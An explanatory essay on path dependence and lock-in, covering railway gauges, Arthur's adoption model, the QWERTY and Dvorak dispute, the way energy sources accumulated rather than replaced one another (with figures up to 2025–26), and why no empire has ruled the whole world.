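A region's railway gauge depended a good deal on when it built its first line. From the late 1830s, many engineers wanted wide track because it left space for bigger locomotives. By the 1860s better designs had removed most of that advantage, and narrow track had become attractive because it could follow sharper curves and so needed fewer tunnels and bridges. Regions that built their first railways by the 1860s therefore chose Stephenson's gauge or a wider one, while those that started later chose Stephenson's or a narrower one. India built both wide and narrow lines, starting with 5 feet 6 inches in the 1850s and adding cheaper metre-gauge lines from the 1870s.

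In the late 1830s and 1840s, Russia, Spain, the Netherlands and the German state of Baden each picked a different broad gauge. Puffert says the engineers chose Russia's gauge because they thought wider track was better, and he rejects the popular belief that it was meant to obstruct an invading army. All four governments came to regret their choice. The Netherlands converted in the 1850s, when it was losing trade to Belgium, which had through trains to Germany. Baden converted in 1854–55. Russia and Spain exchanged little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown large, and by then conversion was very expensive. When Puffert wrote, converting Spain's network was estimated to cost about $5 billion.

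The Australian colonies nearly agreed on a single gauge. New South Wales chose 5 feet 3 inches in the early 1850s and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. It then switched to Stephenson's gauge on the advice of a new chief engineer, after Victoria had already ordered equipment. Fixing the mismatch would have cost no more than £20,000 in 1853. By 1913 the estimate was £12.1 million, and the state governments could not agree on how to split the cost.

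Puffert's figures for 2000 show the result of all these decisions.

| Gauge | Where it is common | Share of world's railways |
|---|---|---|
| 1,435 mm (Stephenson) | North America, most of Europe, China | 58.2% |
| 1,524 mm | Former Soviet Union, Finland, Mongolia | 12.8% |
| 1,067 mm | Southern Africa, Japan, New Zealand | 9.0% |
| 1,000 mm | East Africa, South-East Asia, parts of South America | 8.8% |
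| 1,676 mm, or very close to it | India, Pakistan, Spain, Portugal, Argentina | 7.0% |
| All others | Ireland, Colombia, parts of Australia and Brazil | 4.2% |

Stephenson's share has probably risen since then, because China has laid more than 40,000 km of high-speed line in his gauge. But India has been converting its metre-gauge lines to 1,676 mm since 1992, and well over 90% of its network now has that width. Most of the world does not use this gauge, so India's conversion makes a single world gauge less likely.

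### Arthur's model of chance and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of how this happens. In its simplest version, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between two technologies, A and B.

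Half of these people prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that everyone values their favourite at 10 units more than the other technology, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds r = 0.5 units to its value for whoever comes next. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, a person who prefers B will choose A only if

0.5·n_A > 10 + 0.5·n_B

which means that n_A − n_B must be greater than 10/0.5, or 20. In general, people give up their favourite once the other technology leads by more than their taste advantage divided by r.

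Until A or B leads by 21, everyone chooses the one they prefer. A's lead goes up by one whenever an A-lover arrives and down by one whenever a B-lover does, like a running count of heads minus tails. If A's lead reaches 21, B-lovers choose A as well. Every later choice then widens the gap, so the market has locked in.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), an earlier version of the paper, showed that one technology is certain to take the market eventually, although nobody can predict which one. If A leads by d adopters, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42. This chance starts at 50%, rises to 22/42, or about 52%, if the first adopter chooses A, and reaches 74% with a lead of 10. Lock-in takes 21², or 441, adopters on average. A and B are equally good for the population as a whole, so the winner depends only on the order in which people happen to arrive.

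Lock-in can also leave many people using the losing technology. If lock-in comes after exactly 441 people have chosen, 231 have A and 210 have B. Everyone after that picks A, but if the early adopters never switch, B's share doesn't fall to 1% until 21,000 people have chosen.

The result depends on the benefits continuing to grow. If each technology's benefit stopped growing at its sixteenth user, when it is worth 8 units, no lead could outweigh a taste advantage of 10, and the two would share the market indefinitely. Arthur also considers technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams. In that case people switch to whichever option is behind, and neither can take over.

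The model also allows the worse technology to win. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives an example in which everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 1 unit for every ten adopters. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first person picks A, and so does everyone else, because B never gains any adopters. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters. A company that owned B could prevent this by selling it below cost at first and raising the price later. No one had an incentive to do this for a railway gauge, because no one owned one.

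### Regional winners and the American conversion

Arthur's adopters care about the size of the whole market. Puffert simulated a railway network of 256 local lines on a grid, where builders choose a broad or narrow gauge for each line as they build it. A line gains 1 unit for each neighbour with the same gauge and 0.08 units for every line it can reach without a break of gauge. Its builders also have a random preference worth at most half a unit. Once the grid is full, a line can convert to the other gauge, but it loses 10 units by doing so.

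In one run, the grid filled up with a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks of 15 and 81. A narrow-gauge line on the boundary, with equal numbers of neighbours on each side, would convert if it belonged to the network of 15, because it could then reach 145 more lines, worth 0.08 × 145 = 11.6 units. In the network of 81 it would gain only 79 lines, or 6.3 units, so it would not convert. The small network disappeared, while all but one of the 81 lines kept their gauge. Puffert then repeated the run with the builders' preferences changed by one part in ten thousand, which altered the gauge chosen for a single line, and the narrow gauge took over the whole grid.

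In 79% of the simulation's 1,600 runs, one gauge displaced all the others. The first line had a large influence, since on average two thirds of the later lines ended up with its gauge. A single standard always emerged when conversion was free, but in only 47% of runs when it cost 50% more than in the main version. The simulation has no mountains, cities or national borders, and Puffert says that it does not closely match any real case. The percentages therefore help show which conditions favour a single standard, but not how likely one was in Europe or Asia.

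The 80 lines left on the narrow gauge in the first run were in a position many real railways have faced. No line would gain by converting alone, because it would lose its connections with the other 79. But if all 80 converted together, each would gain access to 176 more lines, worth about 14 units, at a cost of 10.

North America had nine gauge regions in the 1860s, some of which had begun by accident. Ohio, for instance, got its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches because a railway there bought a surplus locomotive from another region. As Midwestern farmers sent more grain to the coast, through trains became more valuable, and large companies bought or leased connecting lines and converted them. By the 1880s the South was the last big exception, with a gauge of 5 feet. The 14 main companies still using it agreed to change together, and at the end of May 1886 their crews moved one rail 3 inches inwards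 along more than 11,000 miles of line in about two days. The new gauge was half an inch wider than Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches, which was close enough for trains to run through.

American rails were easy to shift because most were spiked straight to wooden ties. Brunel's rails lay on long timbers buried in the ground, so converting them was slower and more expensive. Private ownership probably also made conversion easier in America, because companies could buy each other or share the gains, whereas Australia's separate state governments spent decades arguing about who should pay.

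### Gateways between gauges

A gateway is a device or arrangement that lets people who use different standards work together. The simplest one on railways is to move the goods from one train to another where the gauge changes. A third rail lets trains of two gauges share a route if the gauges differ enough to leave room for it. At some borders of the former Soviet Union, workers lift the carriages and swap their bogies, the wheeled frames underneath. Spain has trains whose wheels slide along the axle to a new width as the train rolls slowly through a special section of track.

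Gateways make lock-in less likely because they give users of one standard some of the benefit of the other. Suppose, in the worked example, that a gateway carries over 80% of the benefit. Each new adopter of A then adds 0.5 units to A and 0.4 to B, a difference of 0.1. The lead needed for lock-in rises from 20 to 10/0.1 = 100, and the average number of adopters before lock-in rises from 441 to 101², or about 10,200. A market with only a few hundred customers would probably never lock in.

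But a gateway can also make conversion more likely. In 1866 two American railways with Stephenson's gauge paid a line across southern Ontario to lay a third rail, which joined their separate networks. The larger network gave other companies more reason to convert. When Puffert wrote, Spain was replacing worn-out sleepers with ones that fit either gauge, to make a later change cheaper.

Some countries have instead built a second network beside the first. Japan, whose ordinary lines have a gauge of 1,067 mm, chose Stephenson's gauge for its bullet trains in 1964. Spain did the same for most of its high-speed lines, which have connected with the French network since 2013. The Baltic states, whose existing railways use the Russian gauge, are now building Rail Baltica, a line of about 870 km in Stephenson's gauge from Tallinn to the Polish border. They hope to open it around 2030, and are building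 it in large part to strengthen ties with the rest of the European Union. These lines add to Stephenson's share, but so far they have displaced very little of the older track.

### Did QWERTY beat a better keyboard?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the usual keyboard layout the standard example of path dependence. Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error to stop the metal arms that struck the paper from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout.

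QWERTY had no great lead at first. David estimates that Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880. Over the next decade, other manufacturers brought out typewriters with no arms to jam. Some had a keyboard called the Ideal, with the letters DHIATENSOR in the middle row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words.

David thinks that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, decided the contest. Teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and new typists had a reason to learn the layout on employers' machines. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily learn a new layout, the main producers of the other machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on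 "the wrong system".

Paul David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard came mostly from the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and a colleague patented in the 1930s. The US Navy reported during the Second World War that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors* (1996), their retelling for general readers in Reason, describes the results in a copy of the Navy report that they had tracked down. After 83 hours of retraining on Dvorak keyboards, 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute, an increase of 75%. Another 18, who had extra training on QWERTY, improved by 28%.

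The two figures are not comparable because the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so the real gain may have been 50% or more. The Navy also did not explain in its report how it chose either group. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on studies of this kind, and a later researcher, Earle Strong, said Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

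Strong ran his own test for the US government. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, an unsigned reference article, his typists needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. He then trained them further while a matched group trained on QWERTY, and the Dvorak typists did no better.

Dvorak may still be slightly better than QWERTY. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at 2% to 6%, while the design specialist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and saves 5% of typing time, a typist would need about 2,000 hours of typing to make up the time, or roughly eight years at an hour every working day. Most people who already touch-type would therefore be sensible not to switch.

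A child who hasn't learned to type has no old habit to unlearn, and most computers can switch layouts in seconds. If Dvorak's advantage were large, at least some schools would probably have started teaching it by now. They haven't, which suggests that the gain is small, although a child who learned only Dvorak would also have trouble using other people's computers.

Liebowitz and Margolis have been less successful in challenging David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that typists with other keyboards also won speed contests in the early years, which undermines a popular story that one contest in 1888 decided the outcome. But David's explanation relied mainly on typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did so when QWERTY was taking over. Kay (2011), in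 *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple computer searches to test several claims about the layout's origins, and found strong support for David. Early events therefore probably helped QWERTY to win, though its victory is unlikely to have disadvantaged typists very much.

### Costly lock-in

The larger question is whether markets often get stuck with something clearly worse. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an inferior standard is a real failure only if replacing it would be worth the full cost, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. In a laboratory experiment, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support, but it is weak evidence about keyboards and railways because the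 participants didn't have years of practice or miles of track to abandon.

Britain's coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in than QWERTY. British railways carried coal in very small wagons, many of which belonged to the mines, until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the law required them either to carry those wagons or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worthwhile, so Liebowitz and Margolis could still say that the case does not meet their test.

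### How often does one design win?

In home video, JVC's VHS displaced Sony's Betamax within about ten years. The two formats competed from the mid-1970s, and VHS took an early lead, partly because its tapes were long enough to record an American football game. Film rental shops then stocked more titles for the format that more people owned, and Sony eventually withdrew Betamax. Betamax could not survive regionally, as some railway gauges have, because customers and shops in the same town all wanted the same format. VHS did not dominate for long before DVDs, and then streaming, replaced it.

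Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman looked for this pattern more systematically in a 1990 study of the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries. They counted a design as dominant if it took more than half of new sales or installations and held that share for at least four years. A single dominant design usually emerged after each major technical breakthrough, except where patents prevented it. The dominant design was almost never the breakthrough in its original form, and the next breakthrough started the competition again.

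Three industries in one country are a small sample and may not be typical. The definition of dominance also requires much less than displacement. A design with 55% of new sales counts as dominant, and because the measure leaves out equipment already in use, older designs could still be more widely used. By a similar standard, Stephenson's gauge has dominated the world's railways for most of their history.

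QWERTY has a far higher share, but how fully it has displaced its rivals depends on whether its close variants count as QWERTY. French typists use AZERTY and German typists use QWERTZ, which move only a few letters. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, treats these layouts as one family and argues that each was an efficient adaptation to its users' needs. The family has displaced nearly every other layout for typing in the Latin alphabet, but QWERTY itself has not displaced AZERTY in France or QWERTZ in Germany.

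## Energy sources that were added rather than replaced

Typists use one keyboard layout at a time, but a country can burn wood, coal, oil and gas at once. The world used more coal in 2025 than in any earlier year. Popular histories often describe an age of wood, then of coal, then of oil and gas, which is roughly right for each fuel's share of the world's energy but badly misleading about how much of each fuel people burn.

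No new energy source has yet displaced a major fuel worldwide, although several have done so in particular countries or for particular uses. Solar and wind power may be the first. In 2025 they grew fast enough to stop fossil-fuel electricity generation from rising, but not to reduce it by much.

### Falling shares and growing use

The economic historian Paolo Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, estimated the world's energy use for every year from 1820 to 2020, including food and fodder for working animals as well as fuels and electricity. The table shows four fuels' shares of his total, with the amounts of energy in brackets in millions of tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe).

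| Year | Wood | Coal | Oil | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 54% (210) | 6% (25) | – | – |
| 1910 | 22% (330) | 53% (795) | 3% (44) | 1% (14) |
| 1970 | 8% (488) | 26% (1,558) | 38% (2,247) | 15% (881) |
| 2020 | 4% (595) | 26% (4,065) | 28% (4,449) | 21% (3,283) |

Between 1910 and 2020, coal's share of energy use halved while the amount people used grew fivefold. Over two centuries, wood fell from more than half of all energy to less than 4%, yet people ended up burning nearly three times as much of it. Use of both fuels could grow as their shares fell because total energy use grew about 41-fold over those two centuries.

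The figures for wood are the least reliable in the table. For most of the world, Malanima multiplied rough estimates of use per person by population, so his total tends to rise with population, although use per person fell by about 60%. A separate series in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, a French online reference work, covers all biomass and gives much higher totals. It shows a 9% fall between 1910 and 1950, when Malanima's figure for wood rises by 23%. But both series roughly double over the twentieth century.

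Coal use reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, according to Energy Institute statistics reported in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). The International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 8.84 billion tonnes for the same year, also a record.

Figures for traditional biomass, mostly wood, charcoal, dung and crop waste used for cooking and heating, are much less current. Our World in Data's *Traditional biomass (TWh, substituted energy)* (2025) relies on estimates that end in 2015 and assumes the later values. Malanima's figure for wood in 2020, equivalent to about 25 EJ, is 8% below the 2009 peak in his series. Most of the fall comes in a single year, so it may reflect how he built the series more than any change in how people cook.

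### The forecast that coal would fade

In the late 1970s, Marchetti and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, applied the logistic substitution model to the world's fuels, treating them as competitors for a single market. On a logarithmic chart of each fuel's use relative to that of all the others combined, a fuel gaining market share follows a rising straight line and one losing share follows a falling one.

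The lines fitted the past well, and wars and slumps seemed to hardly disturb them. Marchetti and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the model's forecasts. But in the model a fuel that has begun to decline never recovers, so the model predicted that coal's share would keep shrinking, as wood's had, and that coal would be a minor fuel by the early twenty-first century.

In Malanima's series, coal fell from 41.4% of all energy in 1950 to 26.4% in 1970, so the ratio of coal to all other energy halved in about 20 years, from 0.71 to 0.36. If the ratio had kept falling at that rate, coal would have supplied about 12% of the world's energy in 2000 and 6% in 2020. It actually supplied 24% and 26%. Excluding food and fodder makes the 2020 gap slightly wider, with about 5% projected and 27% actual.

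Even if coal's share of energy had fallen to 6% by 2020, people would still have used nearly 1,000 Mtoe of it that year. That is more than they used in 1910, when coal supplied over half of all energy.

The forecast failed partly because new demand for coal emerged. In North America, the Encyclopédie's series shows coal use falling from 315 Mtoe in 1950 to 228 in 1960, then rising to 572 by 2000. Much of this recovery came from power stations after the 1973 oil crisis. China then industrialised largely on coal, and world coal use rose by more than two thirds between 2000 and 2014. China now accounts for about 56% of world coal use by weight.

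### How a newcomer can help its rival

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that the idea of one fuel replacing another is mistaken. He insists on comparing absolute amounts and describes energy sources as symbiotic, meaning that they have helped each other grow.

The Arts Desk, a British review site, gives several of Fressoz's examples. Coal mines needed timber to prop up their roofs, and steam railways needed timber sleepers. Drillers first raised oil with wooden derricks and shipped it in wooden barrels. Later they needed steel for derricks, drums, tankers and pipelines, and steelmakers needed coal. The Pensive Quill (2025), a blog, reports his present-day example that many households in Africa's big cities cook with charcoal delivered by vehicles that run on oil.

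Economists call two goods substitutes if greater use of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. A new technique can be both a substitute for an old one and a complement to it. It may replace the old technique in some uses while also needing it as an input, as oil needed coal, or making it cheaper to supply, as trucks did for charcoal.

Suppose an old fuel supplies 100 units of energy. A newcomer takes over s units of its work, but producing each unit of the new energy uses up a units of the old fuel. If the newcomer grows to N units, use of the old fuel is

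100 − s + aN

so it rises whenever aN is greater than s. With s = 40 and a = 0.1, the two effects cancel out when N reaches 400. People then use exactly as much of the old fuel as before, although its share has fallen from 100% to 20%.

These numbers are invented, but the formula helps show when complementarity matters. If a is small, the newcomer has to grow to many times the size of the work it took over before it causes a net increase in the use of its rival. That is possible only if people use far more energy in total. Complementarity probably explains part of the growth in older fuels, but rising energy demand seems to explain much more. China's coal boom, for example, had little to do with supplying steel to oil companies.

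Fressoz's timber examples are good evidence that the coal industry needed wood, but weaker evidence that it kept people burning wood. A pit prop is a building material, so its main rival was steel, not coal. Firewood is only one use of wood, so coal could displace firewood in a city while increasing the demand for timber. The Encyclopédie attributes biomass's steady share of world energy since 1971 to growing rural populations in Latin America, Asia and Africa.

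The amount of wood is also uncertain. *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes Fressoz as writing that people fell around 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for burning, three times more than a century ago. Malanima's figures imply an increase of only about 80% between 1920 and 2020. The reviewer also complains that Fressoz's book has little theory to explain its many facts. Fressoz accepts that the link between wood and coal loosened in the second half of the twentieth century.

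Horses complemented mechanical transport before it replaced them. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but people still needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. In Malanima's figures for Western Europe, working animals' fodder rose from 11 Mtoe in 1820 to 20 Mtoe in 1913, a period that spans the railway age. Lorries and tractors then took over the short journeys and the farm work. By 2017 fodder had fallen to about 0.5 Mtoe, and from 2018 Malanima enters it as zero.

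### Countries and jobs that changed fuel

Coal has come close to disappearing in parts of Europe. Western Europe's coal use fell 78%, from 473 Mtoe in 1957 to 103 in 2019. The region's oil use also fell, from 698 Mtoe in 1973 to 505 in 2019.

Britain went further, cutting coal's share of its electricity from nearly two thirds in 1990 to just under one third in 2010 and about 1% ten years later (Ritchie, 2021, *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?*). The country's last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed in September 2024. Ritchie concludes that past energy transitions were slow but future ones don't have to be.

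Displacement is also common within a single use of energy. Electric light has replaced gas and oil lamps in most homes with a reliable electricity supply, and diesel and electric locomotives have replaced steam locomotives on nearly all the world's railways. In these cases the old and new technologies did the same work, and few people wanted both.

Part of the fall in Western Europe's coal use probably occurred because Europe began to import more steel and manufactured goods, which moved some of its coal use abroad. This probably explains much less of the change in British electricity, because Britain generates most of its own power. More importantly, while Western Europe's annual coal use fell by 370 Mtoe between 1957 and 2019, the world's rose by about 2,800 Mtoe.

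Even a regional displacement can reverse. North Americans burned about 97 Mtoe of biomass in 1880, 47 in 1970 and 97 again in 2000, according to the Encyclopédie. Western Europe's use of fuelwood has roughly doubled since the 1930s and is now well above its nineteenth-century level. Drax, in Yorkshire, was once Britain's largest coal-fired power station and now burns wood pellets, mostly from North America.

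### Is solar power replacing fossil fuels?

The headline of an interview, Resilience's *Historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz* (2024), says of the energy transition that "there never was one and there never will be one". The historical record gives considerable support to the first half of this claim at world level, but it can't establish the second. Bickhardt (2025), in *The Accumulation of Energies*, reports that Fressoz's book caused much controversy among French ecological thinkers, but reads it as taking up the challenge of a complete phase-out of fossil fuels, not as a reason to give up. A review in the London Review of Books concludes from the book that history has little to teach about the task ahead, in which case history is also poor evidence that the task is impossible.

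Solar power differs from earlier new energy sources because it supplies the same electricity to the same grid as coal. Oil, by contrast, grew largely by powering cars and aircraft, which coal could not do well. Sunlight is free, so grid operators generally take solar power first and run coal plants less while the sun shines. Batteries can extend this reduction in coal use into the evening.

Solar panels still depend somewhat on fossil fuels, because factories in China make most of them, partly with coal-fired electricity. A panel usually generates as much energy as its manufacture required within a year or two and lasts 25 years or more, so a in the formula above would be less than 0.1. Growing demand for electricity is therefore a bigger obstacle to displacement than the energy needed to make the panels.

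The newest figures suggest that clean power has just caught up with that growth. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, from the energy think tank Ember, reports that a surge in solar power halted the rise in fossil generation. According to Ember's figures for 2025, as reported by Argus Media, electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours (TWh), while output from renewables and nuclear power grew by 887 TWh. Fossil generation therefore fell by about 38 TWh, or 0.2%, and coal generation fell by 0.6%. Solar output rose by 30% and met three quarters of the growth in demand.

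*Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that Ember regards the fall in fossil-fuel power as the first caused by a structural shift to clean power rather than by an economic crisis or other one-off event. Renewables also generated more electricity than coal for the first time since 1919.

The 0.2% fall in fossil generation in 2025 is too small to be sure of. The Energy Institute reports that total generation grew by about 940 TWh, about 90 TWh more than Ember's figure for demand growth, and this difference is more than twice the size of the fall. Evans and Nam describe the Institute's figure for fossil generation as flat. However, the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports, as Ember does, that renewable and nuclear generation grew by more than demand. It seems safe to say that fossil generation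 stopped growing in 2025, but not that a lasting decline has begun, since according to Argus Media it also did not grow in four earlier years this century.

The prospects for displacing fossil fuels depend heavily on how long solar power can keep growing at this rate. Another year of 30% growth would add about 830 TWh, nearly enough to cover 2025's growth in demand without any added wind or nuclear power. Most of what solar added after that could displace fossil fuels, if demand growth did not also speed up.

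Statistics on total energy make a switch from coal to solar power look smaller than it is. They count all the heat in the coal burned in a power station, but only the electricity from a solar panel. A typical coal-fired station turns 100 units of coal into about 40 units of electricity. If solar panels supply those 40 units instead, the statistics show 100 fewer units of coal and only 40 more of solar power. Fossil fuels' share of world energy supply fell from 91% in 1986 to 86.2% in 2025. But Evans and Nam point out that about two thirds of the energy in those fuels is wasted as heat.

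Steelmakers, cement works and chemical plants also use coal. In 2025 both China and India generated less electricity from coal than the year before, which had not happened in 50 years. Yet China's total coal use did not fall and India's fell by only 1%, while use elsewhere rose enough to set the new world record.

Coal use was on course to fall slightly in 2026, but the IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026) now forecasts a rise of 1.2%, to a record 8.94 billion tonnes. Countries with spare coal-fired power stations, including Japan, Korea and some in Europe, have turned to them in place of gas. Britain cannot do this because it has no coal plants left. High oil prices have also led China to make more chemicals from coal.

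## Why no empire has ruled the world

No single empire has ever held much more than a quarter of the world's land, even though it seems possible for one side to conquer all the others. Two governments can't both have the final say over the same land, whereas a country can burn both coal and gas. In some regions, one side did defeat all its rivals. Qin, one of several warring kingdoms in ancient China, had conquered the rest by 221 BC, and Rome later took the entire coast of the Mediterranean.

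Rival European states had conquered most of the world by 1914. Their rivalry probably made them unusually good at war, but it also stopped any one of them from conquering the whole world. Distance, disputed successions and the cost of holding conquered land seem to have limited earlier empires more than rivalry did.

### The largest empires

| Empire | Date | Area (million km²) | Share of world's land | Share of world's people |
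|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | about AD 117 | 5 | 4% | perhaps a fifth to a quarter |
| Han China | about AD 1 | 6 | 4% | perhaps a fifth to a quarter |
| Mongols | about 1280 | 24 | 18% | perhaps a quarter |
| Britain | about 1920 | 35 | 26% | nearly a quarter |

These estimates are rough but widely used, and the land shares leave out Antarctica. The population shares for the first three are much less certain, because few governments before modern times counted all their people. A Han census of AD 2, which recorded just under 60 million, is a rare exception. The earlier Qin empire covered less than half the area of its Han successor.

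Britain ruled about seven times as large a share of the world's land as Rome did, but nearly the same share of its people. Rome and Han China held some of the most crowded farmland of their time, whereas the Mongols ruled large areas of thinly populated steppe and Britain's territory included the Canadian Arctic and the Australian desert.

The table also overstates how much one government controlled. By 1279, when the Mongols finished conquering southern China, their empire had split into four parts, whose rulers sometimes fought each other. Canada and Australia largely governed themselves by 1920.

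In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman gives a far larger figure for Europeans as a group, 84% of the world's land by 1914. This counts all the land Europeans had ever conquered, since his map includes former colonies such as the United States. It also appears to include Europe itself, which has about 8% of the land outside Antarctica. Subtracting Europe and the roughly 22% in the independent countries of the Americas leaves a little over half of the world's land under European rule outside Europe in 1914, including Russia's Asian territories and self-governing dominions such as Canada.

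Hoffman's figure for 1800 is 35%, again including former colonies. It comes from an older history that gave no source. When he repeated the calculation, the result depended on how much of their claimed land Europeans actually controlled.

Philip Hoffman told Caltech Magazine (*The Power of Gunpowder*, 2016) that only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had really escaped European control by 1914. This leaves out smaller countries such as Siam and Ethiopia. Peter Turchin, in a review with the same title as Hoffman's book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, objects that even China and the Ottoman Empire were not truly independent. Britain, for example, had twice gone to war with China over trade.

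Much of European colonial rule was brief. Europeans took most of Africa after 1880 and had lost nearly all of it by 1980, as their colonies became sovereign states. Spain, however, held most of its mainland American empire for about three centuries.

### When rivals fail to unite

According to balance-of-power theory, no empire should win because when one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they will ally against it or build up their own forces. European history fits this fairly well, since coalitions defeated both Louis XIV and Napoleon. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979, believed it applied in every period.

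*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian empire, ancient India and the rise of Rome. The cases span more than two thousand years, and balancing often failed in them. A companion book surveyed more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common in that survey, and Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power.

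*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) gives several reasons why threatened states may fail to unite. Each would rather let the others pay for the war. They may disagree about which state is the main threat, and a ruler may side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour. Some join the strongest side for a share of the spoils. Strengthening their own armies is also difficult, because it often means taking money or privileges from powerful subjects.

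Rivals that delay joining forces against a conqueror can be defeated if it can use the strength of the states it conquers. Suppose one state has 30 units of strength and each of its six rivals has 12. Together the rivals have 72 and should win easily. But if they hold back while the strong state takes two of them and adds their full strength to its own, it will have 54 units and the other four rivals will have 48 in total.

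Within China, the state of Qin did conquer all its rivals. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Victoria Hui explains that Qin broke up the alliances against it through bribery and separate deals, and raised more soldiers and taxes by conscripting peasants and registering land. Ambitious European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed money and sold public offices, which helped them fight the next war but weakened their governments. Hui concludes that neither China's unification nor Europe's division was inevitable. Qin's reforms can't fully explain its success, though, because some of the states it defeated had made similar ones.

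These results are strong evidence against the idea that rivals always restore the balance. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the subject reaches the same conclusion, but thinks a weaker version of the theory may survive.

The results are weaker evidence that one state could rule the world. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which is much less than governing it. A region's dominant state also acquires new neighbours as it expands. Rome faced the Parthian Empire to the east and Germanic tribes to the north. Pressure from an empire could also lead the tribes on its borders to organise their own states. In modern Europe, Russia and later the United States intervened from outside the old centre to oppose the continent's strongest power.

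### Mountains, plains and a simulated Eurasia

Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that geography helped keep Europe divided and China united. Mountains, peninsulas and large islands separate Europe's main regions, whereas two long rivers run through China's fertile heartland and no large island lies close enough to threaten it. Hoffman objected that more than 37% of modern China counts as mountainous, compared with little more than 10% of Europe.

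*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument with a simulation. It divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. Every hexagon began as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation ran to AD 1500 in 500 steps of five years.

Hexagons with better farmland were more likely to be involved in wars. If states i and j fought over a border, the probability that i won a hexagon was

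Yi/(Yi + Yj) × 1/(1 + g)

Here Y is the farm productivity of all the land a state holds, and g measures how hard the terrain and climate make conquest. Suppose one state has 30 units of farmland and its enemy has 10. On easy ground, where g is 0, the larger state wins 75% of the time. On very rugged ground, where g is 2, the larger state wins 25% of the time and the smaller state about 8%, so no land changes hands in two wars out of three. States could also cross narrow seas, though less often and with only part of their resources, and hexagons on a border could break away.

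Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity as the probability that two random points lie in the same state, the index Cederman and colleagues used for Europe. China's average index passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still about 0.2.

They then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered. When they made all land equally productive but kept the physical barriers, the results hardly changed. When they removed the barriers but kept the real differences in farmland, China still unified first, though Europe caught up a few centuries later. The two regions unified at a similar speed only when both the barriers and the farmland differences were removed. The location of the barriers mattered more than how much of the land was mountainous. China's mountains lie mostly in the south and west, away from the large northern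 plain where its empires usually began. Europe's good farmland is more scattered, and the Alps and Pyrenees help to separate Italy and Spain from their neighbours.

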